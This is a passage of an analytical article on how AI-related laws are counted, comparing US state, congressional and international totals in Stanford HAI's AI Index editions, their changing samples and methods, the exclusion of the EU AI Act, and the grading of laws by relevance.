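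If the order had deterred states from passing AI laws, its effect should also have been strongest where the president's party governs or where the most money is at stake. By July 1, AI laws had passed in 61% of the states where Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers, and in 69% of those where Democrats do, a small difference. States with new AI laws averaged $742 million in BEAD funding and states without them averaged $921 million, which fits the theory better. But adding California to the states with laws narrows the gap to $780 million against $874 million. (Brennen's article reverses these last two averages.) Texas, which has the largest BEAD allocation, also raises the average for states without laws, though it had no legislative session in which to pass one.

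The order may have had more influence on what states regulated. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Many of these laws aim to protect children, a subject the order exempts. In 2025, by Brennen's count, only California and New York had enacted companion chatbot laws. Public alarm about chatbots and children could have produced much the same result without the order. States had also begun to retreat from broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration opposes, before Trump signed the order. Dozens of such bills had already failed in 2025. The pressure may also have backfired in some states, since Brennen and colleagues think the 2025 push for a moratorium spurred several Democratic-led states to regulate AI more strongly, including New York with its RAISE Act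 on the most advanced models.

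## How the state count compares with Congress and other countries

US states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, while Congress passed four. Stanford HAI lists this contrast first among the highlights of its 2025 policy chapter, as evidence that states are leading on AI legislation while federal progress is slow.

| Year | Proposed in Congress | Passed by Congress | Share passed | Passed by states | Average per state |
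|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 | 9 | 10% | 21 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | 171 (first reported as 181) | 1 | 0.6% | 49 (first reported as 38) | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 221 | 4 | 1.8% | 131 | 2.6 |

### Fifty legislatures and one Congress

The 50 state legislatures passed 131 laws, an average of 2.6 each, which is fewer than Congress passed. Only seven states passed more than four, another seven passed exactly four, and the other 36 passed fewer. In 2022, Congress passed nine AI-related laws, more than any state, compared with five in California.

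The counting rule also favors the states. The AI Index added laws from MultiState's list to its state count for 2024, but the 2025 appendix mentions no such addition for Congress.

The total of 131 matters to a company that operates nationwide, because it may have to follow laws in every state. The average is a better guide to whether Congress is unusually inactive. Neither figure reflects how far a law reaches. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to share intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. It counts as one law but applies across the country, while the 29 state laws on explicit deepfakes that MultiState counted for 2024 each apply in only one state.

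Congress passed fewer than half as many AI-related laws in its 2023–24 term as in the previous one, while the states passed many more. Whole two-year terms are easier to compare than single years because a bill introduced in the first year can pass in the second. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition gives 134 proposals and three laws for 2021. Adding 2022 brings the 2021–22 term to 222 proposals and 12 laws. The 2023–24 term had 392 proposals and five laws.

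The policy chapter of the 2026 edition no longer reports how many AI bills Congress considers and passes each year. Stanford HAI instead counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, which measures attention rather than lawmaking. There were 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

### AI provisions inside larger laws

Congress often passes AI measures as part of larger laws, especially the yearly defense act. According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the act includes smaller bills that legislators first proposed separately. If Congress merges ten AI bills into it, the AI Index counts 11 proposals and one law, even though all ten measures took effect. Omnibus laws thus lower both the number of laws counted and the apparent share of proposals that pass.

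George Washington University's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) gives two examples of AI measures that Congress passed within larger defense acts. The Advancing American AI Act was part of the 2023 defense act, and Division E of the 2021 defense act also contains AI measures. Some later proposals for AI task forces and reports seem to overlap with what these laws had already set up, so not every failed bill leaves a gap in federal policy.

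States also pass omnibus laws, such as California's budget. The undercount is probably larger for Congress, which passes fewer and bigger laws, but the AI Index does not estimate it for Congress or the states.

### Federal regulations

The count of laws also excludes federal regulations. The AI Index counts these separately by searching the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, for "artificial intelligence". It found 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The 2024 figure is about 15 times the number of AI-related laws that Congress passed that year.

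Many of the federal regulations counted in the AI Index do little to regulate AI. Stanford HAI graded the 25 regulations from 2023 by relevance and found that 14 mentioned AI only in passing, while four were mainly about it. Its examples for 2024 include guidance from the Federal Election Commission that existing law on misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology a campaign uses.

The count also includes executive orders. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the regulations in 2025, while the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most in 2024, with 14. The 2026 edition's examples include President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so the count includes measures meant to reduce AI regulation.

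These figures show that the federal government did more about AI in 2024 than pass four laws. But adding them only to the federal side would skew the comparison against the states, because the AI Index does not count state agency rules.

### The changing international sample

In 2024, US states passed more than three times as many AI-related laws as the legislatures of 116 countries and territories combined, including Congress. This is partly because the international count, like the federal one, excludes laws passed by states or provinces. A single national law can also cover what US states address in dozens of separate laws.

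The international series is harder to follow over time than the state series, because its sample has changed in every edition.

| Edition | Year covered | Laws passed | Sample | US total since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 18 | 25 countries | 13 |
| 2023 | 2022 | 37 | 127 countries | 22 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 28 | 128 countries | 23 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 40 | 116 geographic areas | 27 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 11 | G20 countries, from Digital Policy Alert | 25 |

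The apparent doubling between 2021 and 2022 comes mostly from the larger sample. Stanford HAI found 18 laws for 2021 in 25 countries, but the 2024 edition's chart, which covers 128 countries, shows 30 for that year. The chart also raises the 2022 figure from 37 to 39, so the increase across the same set of countries was 30%.

The 2025 edition covered fewer countries because the team had trouble accessing some legislative databases. In a footnote, the team gives this as the reason its totals differ from earlier reports. Covering fewer countries should lower the totals, but the number of laws passed since 2016 rose from 148 to 204. Only 40 of the 56 extra laws date from 2024, so the team must have added at least 16 older ones. As with the 2023 state count, Stanford HAI does not explain the increase.

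The AI Index changed both the countries it covers and its source in the 2026 edition, so the fall from 40 laws to 11 is not evidence that countries lost interest in AI legislation. The new count covers only the G20, a group of large economies, so it leaves out Belgium and Portugal, which passed five laws each in 2024. At least 19 of that year's 40 laws came from G20 countries, so the narrower sample explains at most 21 laws of the 29-law drop. The rest probably comes from the new source, a database of digital regulation called Digital Policy Alert, since no year on the new G20 chart reaches 19 laws.

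### Why Russia went from 20 laws to five

The new source makes a large difference to Russia's count. The 2025 edition counts 20 Russian laws for 2016 to 2024, including seven from 2024. The 2026 edition counts only five for 2016 to 2025, and says that countries such as Russia had passed very few AI-specific laws, "if any".

The running totals fell between editions for five of the nine countries whose figures appear in both editions' charts, which couldn't happen if the later edition had only added a year using the same method.

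| Country | 2016–24, 2025 edition | 2016–25, 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| France | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| China | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 | +6 |

The old method counted any national law that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the country's own language. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes the new method, which uses automated searches for several terms, including "machine learning", and then AI-based analysis and manual checks to identify the relevant laws.

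More search terms should find more laws, which may explain the increase for Japan. The later checks probably removed laws that mention AI only in passing, which could explain much of the fall for Russia. But some of Russia's laws were clearly about AI. The 2022 edition describes a 2020 law that set up a five-year experiment in Moscow to help develop and introduce AI. Digital Policy Alert may also cover Russian legislation less fully than the AI Index team did, but neither Stanford HAI nor Our World in Data compares the two lists.

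The 2026 edition still describes a search for one phrase in state laws, not the new method used for national laws. Its counts of 150 state laws and 11 national laws therefore differ in method as well as in the kind of legislature they cover.

### Why the EU AI Act does not count

The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act in March 2024. The law bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for others according to their risk. It applies in all 27 member states but is not among the 40 laws counted for 2024.

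According to the 2025 appendix, the count includes only laws passed by "state-level legislative bodies", where "state" means a country rather than a US state. This excludes laws passed by the EU, a supranational body, but the appendix says that future editions may cover laws made at that level.

The 2024 edition counted EU regulations separately by searching the EU's legal database for the same phrase. It found 46 in 2021, 22 in 2022 and 32 in 2023. The next edition dropped this count, which would then have included the AI Act. The 2026 edition's G20 chart lists only countries, so it omits the EU, which is also a G20 member.

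The EU act is not itself counted, but it can still affect the figures through the national laws that accompany it. Each such law adds one to the count of the country that passes it. Italy passed one in 2025, which the 2026 edition profiles.

China's total for 2016 to 2025 is only one law, for a similar reason. Its regulators issued mandatory labeling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025, but these did not come from the national legislature.

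### Grading laws by relevance

The 2024 edition tried to separate laws about AI from laws that merely mention it. Two people graded each national law's relevance to AI, and a third settled any disagreement. Of the 28 laws passed in 2023, two were graded high, 18 medium and eight low.

- **High:** the law is fundamentally about AI. An example is the US AI Training Act of 2022, which requires AI training for federal workers who buy goods and services.
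- **Medium:** the law has significant AI provisions but a broader purpose. The defense act for 2022 is an example.
- **Low:** the law mentions AI only in passing. One US spending act for 2019 qualified because it encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as AI.

The international total fell from 39 laws in 2022 to 28 in 2023, but almost the entire decline was in laws that mention AI in passing, which fell from 18 to eight. Laws graded as medium or high relevance fell only from 21 to 20.

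No edition has graded state laws, so the same check isn't possible for their rise from 49 to 131. Under these definitions, Colorado's AI Act and Vermont's 2022 law creating an AI division would rank high, while California's 2022 budget would rank low. If low-relevance laws were as common among the 131 as among national laws in 2022 and 2023, they would number between 37 and 60. The true number could be outside that range because the state count also includes laws from MultiState's list.

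The team also labeled national laws of medium or high relevance as expansive if they promoted AI, restrictive if they limited its use, or both. Applied to the states, these labels would distinguish between two laws that each now add one to the 2025 count: California's SB 53, which imposes duties on AI developers, and Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits what the government can restrict.

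Grading the state laws would not have taken much more work, because the 2024 edition covered only 38 of them for 2023, all in English, compared with 148 national laws from 32 countries in many languages.
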